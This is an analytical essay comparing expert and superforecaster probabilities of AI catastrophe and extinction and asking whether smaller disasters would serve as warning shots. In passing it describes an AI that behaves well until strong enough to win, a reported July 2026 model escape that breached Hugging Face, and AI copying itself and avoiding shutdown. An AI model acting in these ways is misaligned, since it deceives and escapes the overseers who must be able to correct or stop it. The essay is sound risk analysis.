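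Extinction would kill only ten times as many people as a catastrophe, but the probability falls much more over this tenfold rise in deaths than over each earlier one. In the experts' forecasts for 2050, it falls about as much between the deaths of a tenth of humanity and extinction as it does between 50 deaths and a million. This fits the sceptics' argument about remote populations.

### Why these points don't make one curve

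The chance each group would give to a million deaths by 2050 depends on how its probabilities fall between the two known points. A steady fall would give about 14% for the experts and 5% for the superforecasters. But the rate of 1.9 is only an average over seven tenfold rises in deaths. The superforecasters' probability could instead drop from 70% to 7% between 50 and 500 deaths, then decline slowly, and still match both known points.

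The financial thresholds are a bigger problem. If half of the superforecasters' 70% covered events that cause $100 billion in damage but kill fewer than 50 people, the starting point for deaths would be 35%. The average fall would change only from 1.9 to 1.7, but every probability near the lower end of the curve would be badly wrong.

The rate at which probability falls as harm grows has no clear meaning when the thresholds for deaths and dollars rise by different amounts. *Probability of AI-Caused Disaster* gives two Metaculus forecasts for AI malfunctions before 2032: 80% for at least 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, and 25% for at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion. The probability falls by a factor of 3.2 per tenfold rise in deaths, but by only 1.7 per tenfold rise in dollars, because the financial threshold rises 200-fold.

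Forecasts can give a larger disaster a higher probability when its deadline is later. On Manifold, bettors gave a 32% chance to an AI disaster with a million deaths or $100 billion in damage before 2030, and 44% to one with a million deaths or $1 trillion in damage before 2070. These forecasts are consistent because the second question covers 40 more years. Other Manifold prices were inconsistent, with 56% for at least 10,000 deaths before 2029 and 55% for at least 1,000 by the same date. Fewer than 15 people had traded on each of these last two questions.

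### Why the Delphi and tournament forecasts for 2030 differ

The forecasts appear to conflict most over the next few years. The Delphi experts gave dangerous capabilities alone a 21.5% chance of causing a catastrophe by September 2030. In the tournament, AI experts gave an AI catastrophe of any kind a 0.35% chance by the end of 2030, and superforecasters gave it 0.01%. The Delphi figure is about 60 times that of the tournament's AI experts and more than 2,000 times that of the superforecasters.

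Saeri and colleagues attribute the difference to their more lenient definition, which sets the threshold at a million deaths rather than 800 million. The size of that effect depends on how fast probability falls as the death toll rises. LEAP's experts put the chance of a major harm event by 2031 at roughly 15.5%. Comparing that with the tournament experts' 0.35% implies that probability falls by a factor of 1.7 for each tenfold rise in deaths. At that rate, it would fall by a factor of about five between a million deaths and 820 million, so the Delphi figure would still be about 13 times too high to match the tournament experts' forecast.

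The deadlines explain little, since they are only months apart, and the Delphi experts were forecasting over a shorter period, five years instead of eight. They answered three years later than the tournament experts, after a great deal of progress in AI. But LEAP's experts answered later still, used the same threshold as the tournament, and forecast 1% for 2030 even if progress is rapid, only about three times the tournament experts' figure.

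The use of means could matter more. A mean of 21.5% among 120 experts is compatible with a median of 5%, for example if 70 of them answered 5% and the other 50 answered about 45%. That alone would account for a fourfold difference. Saeri and colleagues report sharp disagreement over the probability of catastrophe, so the mean and median probably differ, though perhaps not by that much.

An event can also reach the Delphi threshold without mass death. In the full scale that MIT FutureTech reproduces, for example, a collapse of infrastructure across a continent counts as catastrophic. The version in the paper gives "multiple countries without power" as an example of such a collapse. Spain and Portugal lost power for much of a day in April 2025, so if AI had caused that blackout, an expert could arguably have put it at the top level.

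LEAP provides a useful check on how much these other harms and the choice of respondents matter. Any single event that kills a million people or does $100 billion in damage is also a major harm event. LEAP's question should therefore get the higher probability, especially with a deadline more than a year later. Yet its experts' 15.5% is below the Delphi panel's 21.5% for just one category of risk. The death threshold can't explain this, because LEAP's is far lower. The explanation must be some mixture of intangible harms, losses that build up over many events, the use of means and a more worried panel. (On the other reading of LEAP's timing question, the 15.5% could be as high as 25%.)

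The effect of who answered is the hardest to isolate, because no group has answered both the Delphi and the tournament questions. It could be large, since the five AI experts in the tournament who best predicted other people's answers gave 0.03% for 2030, less than a tenth of the figure for AI experts in general. The Delphi experts rated only their own specialities, and many had volunteered.

These differences are enough to reconcile the two groups of experts. After adjusting by a factor of five for the death threshold and up to four for the mean, the Delphi figure is about three times the tournament's, and harms that kill few people could easily account for the rest. The superforecasters' 0.01% is much harder to reconcile with the Delphi forecasts. Even if the superforecasters' probability falls faster with size, by a factor of 20 between a million deaths and 820 million, and the Delphi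 median is only 5%, the two still differ by a factor of about 25. The superforecasters differ by a similar factor, 35, from the tournament's own AI experts, who answered the same question.

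## What the gap between catastrophe and extinction says about warning shots

Both groups in the 2022 tournament thought AI was much more likely to kill a tenth of humanity than to kill nearly everyone. Hadshar reports median forecasts for 2100 of 2.13% for AI catastrophe and 0.38% for AI extinction among superforecasters, and 12% and 3% among AI experts. Subtracting extinction from catastrophe leaves 1.75 percentage points for the superforecasters and 9 for the experts. So about 82% of the superforecasters' probability of AI catastrophe, and 75% of the experts', was for catastrophes short of extinction.

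The gap between forecasts of catastrophe and extinction seems to suggest that humanity will probably get a warning, since survivors would know what AI can do and have strong reason to prevent something worse. The case looks stronger among the participants who best predicted other people's answers. The median forecasts of the superforecasters in this group imply that 95% of AI catastrophes would stop short of extinction, and those of the experts imply 92%.

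The argument is also stronger if AI improves gradually, because weaker systems would then go wrong before stronger ones and do less damage. Rosenberg and colleagues report that in FRI's adversarial collaboration, an opponent of the sceptics who was asked for their best arguments wrote that "dangers will be apparent before they reach critical levels".

But the forecasts support only the claim that most AI catastrophes wouldn't end in extinction. The hope of a warning depends on a different claim, that AI would probably cause a smaller catastrophe before it caused extinction. Most falls don't kill the climber, but we can't infer from this whether the climbers who die in falls had fallen before.

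### Four possible histories

This example uses two hypothetical people, one who gave the experts' median answers and one who gave the superforecasters'. A catastrophe counts as "earlier" if it is separate from the extinction and comes long enough before it for people to react. The century can then go in four ways, and the table shows two sets of beliefs that fit each person's answers.

| What AI does by 2100 | Experts, always a warning | Experts, never a warning | Superforecasters, always a warning | Superforecasters, never a warning |
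|---|---|---|---|---|
| No catastrophe | 88% | 88% | 97.87% | 97.87% |
| Catastrophe, no extinction | 9% | 9% | 1.75% | 1.75% |
| Catastrophe, then extinction | 3% | 0% | 0.38% | 0% |
| Extinction with no earlier catastrophe | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0.38% |

In both expert columns, the chance of a catastrophe is 12% and the chance of extinction is 3%. Any other split of the 3% between the last two rows would also match these two forecasts, so the share of extinctions that follow an earlier catastrophe could be anything from 0% to 100%.

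Survivors of a catastrophe would face very different risks in the two columns. In the first, a survivable catastrophe has a 12% chance of happening, and extinction follows in a quarter of cases. In the second, it has a 9% chance, and extinction never follows. The experts' implied 25% chance of escalation is therefore the risk survivors would face only if every extinction follows a survivable catastrophe.

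Both groups expected a warning on this scale, if it came at all, to come after 2030. The experts gave an AI catastrophe a 0.35% chance by 2030, so at most about 12% of the extinction risk they forecast for this century could come from extinctions that follow a catastrophe by that date. For the superforecasters, the maximum is under 3%. The forecasts for 2050 set no such limit, because the chance of a survivable catastrophe by then is high enough that one could precede extinction in every case where extinction comes later.

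Participants had reasons for expecting either kind of history. Hadshar lists arguments that AI could improve itself and very quickly become powerful, that it might only need to succeed once, and that people may get only a few attempts at making it safe. A capable system might also behave well until it was strong enough to win, in which case the most dangerous systems would give the least warning. Others expected that people would defend themselves, that safety research would keep growing, and that AI would help with that research.

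### How often catastrophes would have to happen

The low overall risk of catastrophe makes it less likely that a survivable one would come before extinction. Suppose that AI catastrophes happen at random, at a steady rate, and that each has the same chance of causing extinction. To match the experts' forecasts of 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, the average number of catastrophes in the period must be about 0.128, including 0.030 extinctions and 0.097 catastrophes with survivors. If extinction happens, it comes on average about halfway through the period, so an average of about 0.05 survivable catastrophes would come before it. Under these assumptions, about 5% of extinctions would follow an earlier catastrophe. For the superforecasters, the same calculation gives less than 1%.

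Warnings become common only if catastrophes cluster in the same futures. Suppose AI has a 12.6% chance of being a very dangerous technology, in which case it causes an average of three catastrophes, each with a 9% chance of causing human extinction. Otherwise it causes none. The overall forecasts are still 12% for catastrophe and 3% for extinction, but now about 64% of extinctions follow an earlier catastrophe.

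Clustering is plausible, because a race between companies or a basic flaw in how they train AI could cause one disaster after another. But the example also assumes that people carry on much as before after the first catastrophe. It includes many warnings because nobody acts on them, whereas people who hope for a warning want it to prompt action.

### Why 800 million deaths is a poor warning shot

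An AI disaster that barely met the tournament's threshold for catastrophe today would kill about ten times as many people as the Second World War. People would notice, but they might not be able to do much about it, because some outcomes between catastrophe and extinction are already irreversible.

Under the tournament's definitions, a permanent collapse to fewer than a million people would count as a catastrophe but not extinction if at least 5,000 people survived. A future in which AI kills a tenth of humanity and permanently rules the rest would also count. In both cases, the survivors could understand exactly what went wrong and still be unable to use that knowledge.

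A catastrophe could also prevent extinction without teaching people about the danger of AI. A nuclear war caused partly by AI might destroy the chip factories and power stations that more advanced AI would need. The survivors would be safer from AI for a while, even if they didn't know it had helped cause the war.

They might also draw the wrong lesson, according to *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to Soares and a co-author's book *If Anyone Builds It*. The supplement describes a terrorist who uses AI to make a bioweapon that "decimates the population". Taken literally, that means killing one in ten people, which would just about meet the tournament's definition of a catastrophe. AI companies might respond that the real danger is bad people using AI, and that they must hurry to build better AI to defend against pandemics. If the terrorist had first needed to trick the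 model into helping, the companies might argue that a smarter model would have noticed the trick.

The example shows how people could misread a disaster, but not that they probably would. Governments seem unlikely to accept the companies' explanation after 800 million deaths. But they might well restrict access to biological tools and dangerous models while leaving companies free to build systems that could escape human control.

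### What smaller disasters add

A warning could be much smaller than that. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that experts put the chance of a major harm event by 2050 at 62% and superforecasters put it at 70%, so both groups consider some early event more likely than not.

These forecasts still don't guarantee that a smaller catastrophe would come before an extinction. Suppose a forecaster gives a 62% chance to a separate event of this size by 2050 and a 3% chance to extinction by 2100. The smaller event could then come first in all of the futures that end in extinction, or in none of them. For the two numbers alone to guarantee an earlier event in at least half of those futures, the smaller event would need at least a 98.5% chance, leaving at most 1.5 percentage points for futures without one.

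To get a more useful estimate, we have to assume something about how often these events happen. A steady risk of 3.9% a year fits the experts' 62%. If that rate continues and is unrelated to the risk of extinction, the chance of at least one major harm event beforehand is about:

- 30% for an extinction in mid-2035
- 62% for one at the end of 2050
- 86% for one in mid-2075

The risk of having no warning is therefore greatest if AI becomes extremely dangerous soon. These estimates would be too low if the same careless practices caused both accidents and extinction. They could be too high if the world got very good at preventing ordinary accidents but not at controlling much more capable systems.

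Natural pandemics are an example of smaller disasters that keep happening. The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) counts four in the past century that killed at least a million people: COVID, HIV/AIDS, the Hong Kong flu and the flu of 1957–58. That is about 4% a year, almost the same as the AI rate above. Any natural pandemic that threatened humanity's survival would therefore almost certainly come after smaller ones. But the first three didn't prevent the fourth, and Samotsvety's forecasters still gave a 22% chance to another within ten years.

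Those were at least all disease outbreaks, so people could learn about future pandemics from them. The first major AI disaster may have little in common with what could later cause extinction. LEAP's panelists most often expected it to come from errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. After a blackout caused by faulty software, engineers would learn to test more carefully, but they would gain little evidence about whether a more advanced system might deliberately resist being switched off.

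If Anyone Builds It argues more generally that "superintelligences don't give warning shots", because humanity has already lost once it has a superintelligent opponent. A useful warning would almost have to come from a much weaker system, and people could then dismiss it as a problem with weak systems. This is a strong objection to relying on an attempted takeover as the warning, but it's less convincing as a reason to ignore weaker systems altogether, because they could show the same tendencies on a scale people can survive.

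People could learn more from a small incident than from a large one. In July 2026, an OpenAI model broke out of containment and breached the AI platform Hugging Face. Axios reported that the incident added to the debate about what can go wrong. It was far smaller than a major harm event, but a model escaping its testing environment is much more like a loss of control than a blackout is.

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* examines three commonly discussed kinds of warning: AI-caused pandemics, military uses of AI, and cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Its criteria for an effective warning include being likely to happen and coming early enough for people to react. It concludes that quite plausibly no warning shot will lead to an adequate response, so policymakers shouldn't wait for one. Cyberattacks and military systems are also among the causes of a major harm event that LEAP's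 panelists named most often, so such an event could be likely and still fail as a warning.

### How a successful warning changes the forecast

Anyone who forecasts extinction has to guess how people will react to earlier disasters. Consider two forecasters who both give a 60% chance to a serious warning and a 3% chance to extinction. One thinks that people will ignore the warning, so the risk of extinction is 3% whether or not it comes. The other thinks it will lead to strict rules that cut the risk to 1%, while the risk without a warning is 6%:

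0.6 × 1% + 0.4 × 6% = 3%

The first forecaster thinks warnings are equally common in every kind of future, so 60% of extinctions follow one. The second expects warnings just as often but thinks they would prevent most of the extinctions that would otherwise follow. In that forecast, only 0.6 of the 3 percentage points of extinction risk, or 20%, come after a warning. A low chance of a warning before extinction can therefore mean either that warnings are rare or that they help prevent it.

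The second forecaster's 3% already includes the benefit of the warning, so lowering it again because "we'll probably get a warning" counts that benefit twice.

A warning is also evidence of danger, and participants in Rosenberg and colleagues' study disagreed about whether that would outweigh the benefit of being warned. If testers found by 2030 that AI systems could copy themselves and avoid being shut down, one concerned participant would add ten percentage points to their estimate of the probability of existential catastrophe, because it would mean powerful AI was closer. Another would worry a bit less, because it would show that the testers were doing their job well. A third didn't know how the effects would balance.

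When the concerned group had an hour to think, escalating deaths lowered their median estimate. FRI's researchers later told a reader this was mostly because participants expected such events to make people take the risk more seriously.

The concerned group did think a strong response would be a very good sign. Their median estimate of existential catastrophe was 9% if countries enforced an international pause in AI research of at least six months by 2030, and about 22% if they didn't. A world that could agree on a pause may be safer even without one, which could explain part of that difference. The group gave such a pause only a 5% chance.

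### What the conditional forecasts imply

The most direct evidence comes from the answers in FRI's conditional trees study. Bayes' rule turns them around:

P(warning, given extinction) = P(warning) × P(extinction, given warning) / P(extinction)

The last fraction is the multiplier that McCaslin and colleagues report. For developers trying to disable a power-seeking AI system by 2050, the experts' 54% chance and multiplier of 1.4 give 0.54 × 1.4, or 76%. The experts also said that without such an attempt, the risk of extinction would fall to about 0.6 of its previous level, which gives 1 − 0.46 × 0.6, or 72%. Their answers therefore imply that if extinction happens, there is about a three-in-four chance that it will follow at least one such attempt, since developers have to be alive to make one.

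That is less reassuring than it sounds, because the event needn't be alarming. An AI system that cost over $5 million and opened a bank account on its own would qualify if its developers then tried to disable it. The breach of Hugging Face may already count, if OpenAI tried to disable the model afterwards. Only five experts answered the question, and multiplying their averages is a rough way to combine their views.

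The same multiplication gives probabilities above 100% for some of the superforecasters' answers, including those about a million unintended deaths. Their later survey avoids this problem by asking them to spread 100% over every combination of four events. Two of those events are the million deaths with a failed response, and experts judging that extinction-level pathogens are feasible.

If none of the four happened, the risk of extinction would fall to about 30% of its previous level. At least about 70% of the risk therefore lies in futures where one or more of them happens. Even these sceptical forecasters thought, on average, that extinction would usually come after some early sign.

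Large disasters account for less of the extinction risk. The superforecasters gave a 2.8% chance that both the million deaths and the pathogen finding would happen, and in that case they put the risk of extinction at 6.21% instead of 0.94%. Those futures account for about 19% of their total extinction risk. Adding futures with the deaths but not the pathogen finding would raise that share, but McCaslin and colleagues' simplified results don't show by how much. These figures are averages of seven people's answers, so one or two answers could have a large effect on them.

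Rosenberg and colleagues' study allows a similar calculation for warnings by 2030. The table's figures for a later catastrophe come from applying Bayes' rule to each camp's medians.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned, chance of event | Concerned, given existential catastrophe by 2100 | Sceptics, chance of event | Sceptics, given existential catastrophe by 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developers try to disable a power-seeking AI | 30% | 42% | 5% | 8% |
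| Testers find that AI can copy itself, gain resources and avoid shutdown | 25% | 27% | 1% | 9% |
| A "warning shot" (FRI's label) | 17% | 23% | 3% | 7% |
| Two events in which AI kills large, increasing numbers of people | 5% | 4% | 0.25% | 3% |

The sceptics' percentages are low partly because they expected most of the danger to come long after 2030, which leaves decades for other warnings. The deadline matters less for the concerned group, who expected AI to become dominant by about 2045. Both camps thought escalating deaths were the least likely of these signs to come before a catastrophe. The concerned group thought it about ten times as likely that developers would first catch an AI system seeking power. On these figures, someone waiting for a mass-casualty accident before taking AI risk seriously would probably miss earlier signs.

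### Questions that would settle it

Researchers could ask about warnings directly, with questions like these:

1. If AI causes human extinction by 2100, how likely is it that a separate AI-driven event killed at least 50 people a year or more beforehand? How likely is it for 10,000 deaths, and for a million?
2. How long before the extinction would the first such event happen? How likely is a gap of more than five years?
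3. Would the two have the same kind of cause, such as deliberate misuse, a simple malfunction, or an AI system pursuing its own goals?
4. How likely is extinction after such an event if governments respond with strict international rules, and how likely is it if they don't?

Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an 80% chance that a deadly event would precede an extinction. If one did, they give a 50% chance that it would come more than five years earlier, and if so, a 40% chance that the two would have similar causes. Together these imply a 16% chance of an early and relevant warning before an extinction. A headline that reported only the 80% would lead people to greatly overestimate the chance of a useful warning.

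None of the tournaments, panels or surveys asked all of this, though a question covering part of it already exists. One expert interviewed for the conditional trees study imagined costly warning shots that nobody knew how to respond to. FRI turned this into a question about two AI disasters at least two years apart, each causing at least 200 deaths or $2 billion in damage. The question would have shown how often forecasters expect a first warning to fail, but the main survey left it out.

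Another expert imagined a disaster that led the US, China and other countries to work closely together on AI safety. The final question was only whether an international organisation with certain members and a $20 million budget would exist, with no mention of the disaster. A "yes" would show that countries had cooperated, but not that a warning had persuaded them to.

The closest thing to a forecast of the interval comes from an informal discussion on an online forum. One AI safety researcher gave a 12% chance that any warning shot would occur, a 6% chance that one would occur more than six years before AGI determines humanity's fate, and a 10% chance that one would occur in the last six years. The last two figures add up to more than 12% because both could happen. Another participant put the chance of at least one warning shot at 75%. The estimates may differ partly because the two participants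 would count different events as warning shots, which is why the questions above specify a number of deaths.

Superforecasters might find these questions difficult because they would have to describe the years before an extinction that most of them consider very unlikely. FRI could first ask what would come before an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity. Superforecasters find such a catastrophe easier to imagine, and LEAP's members have already made forecasts about it.
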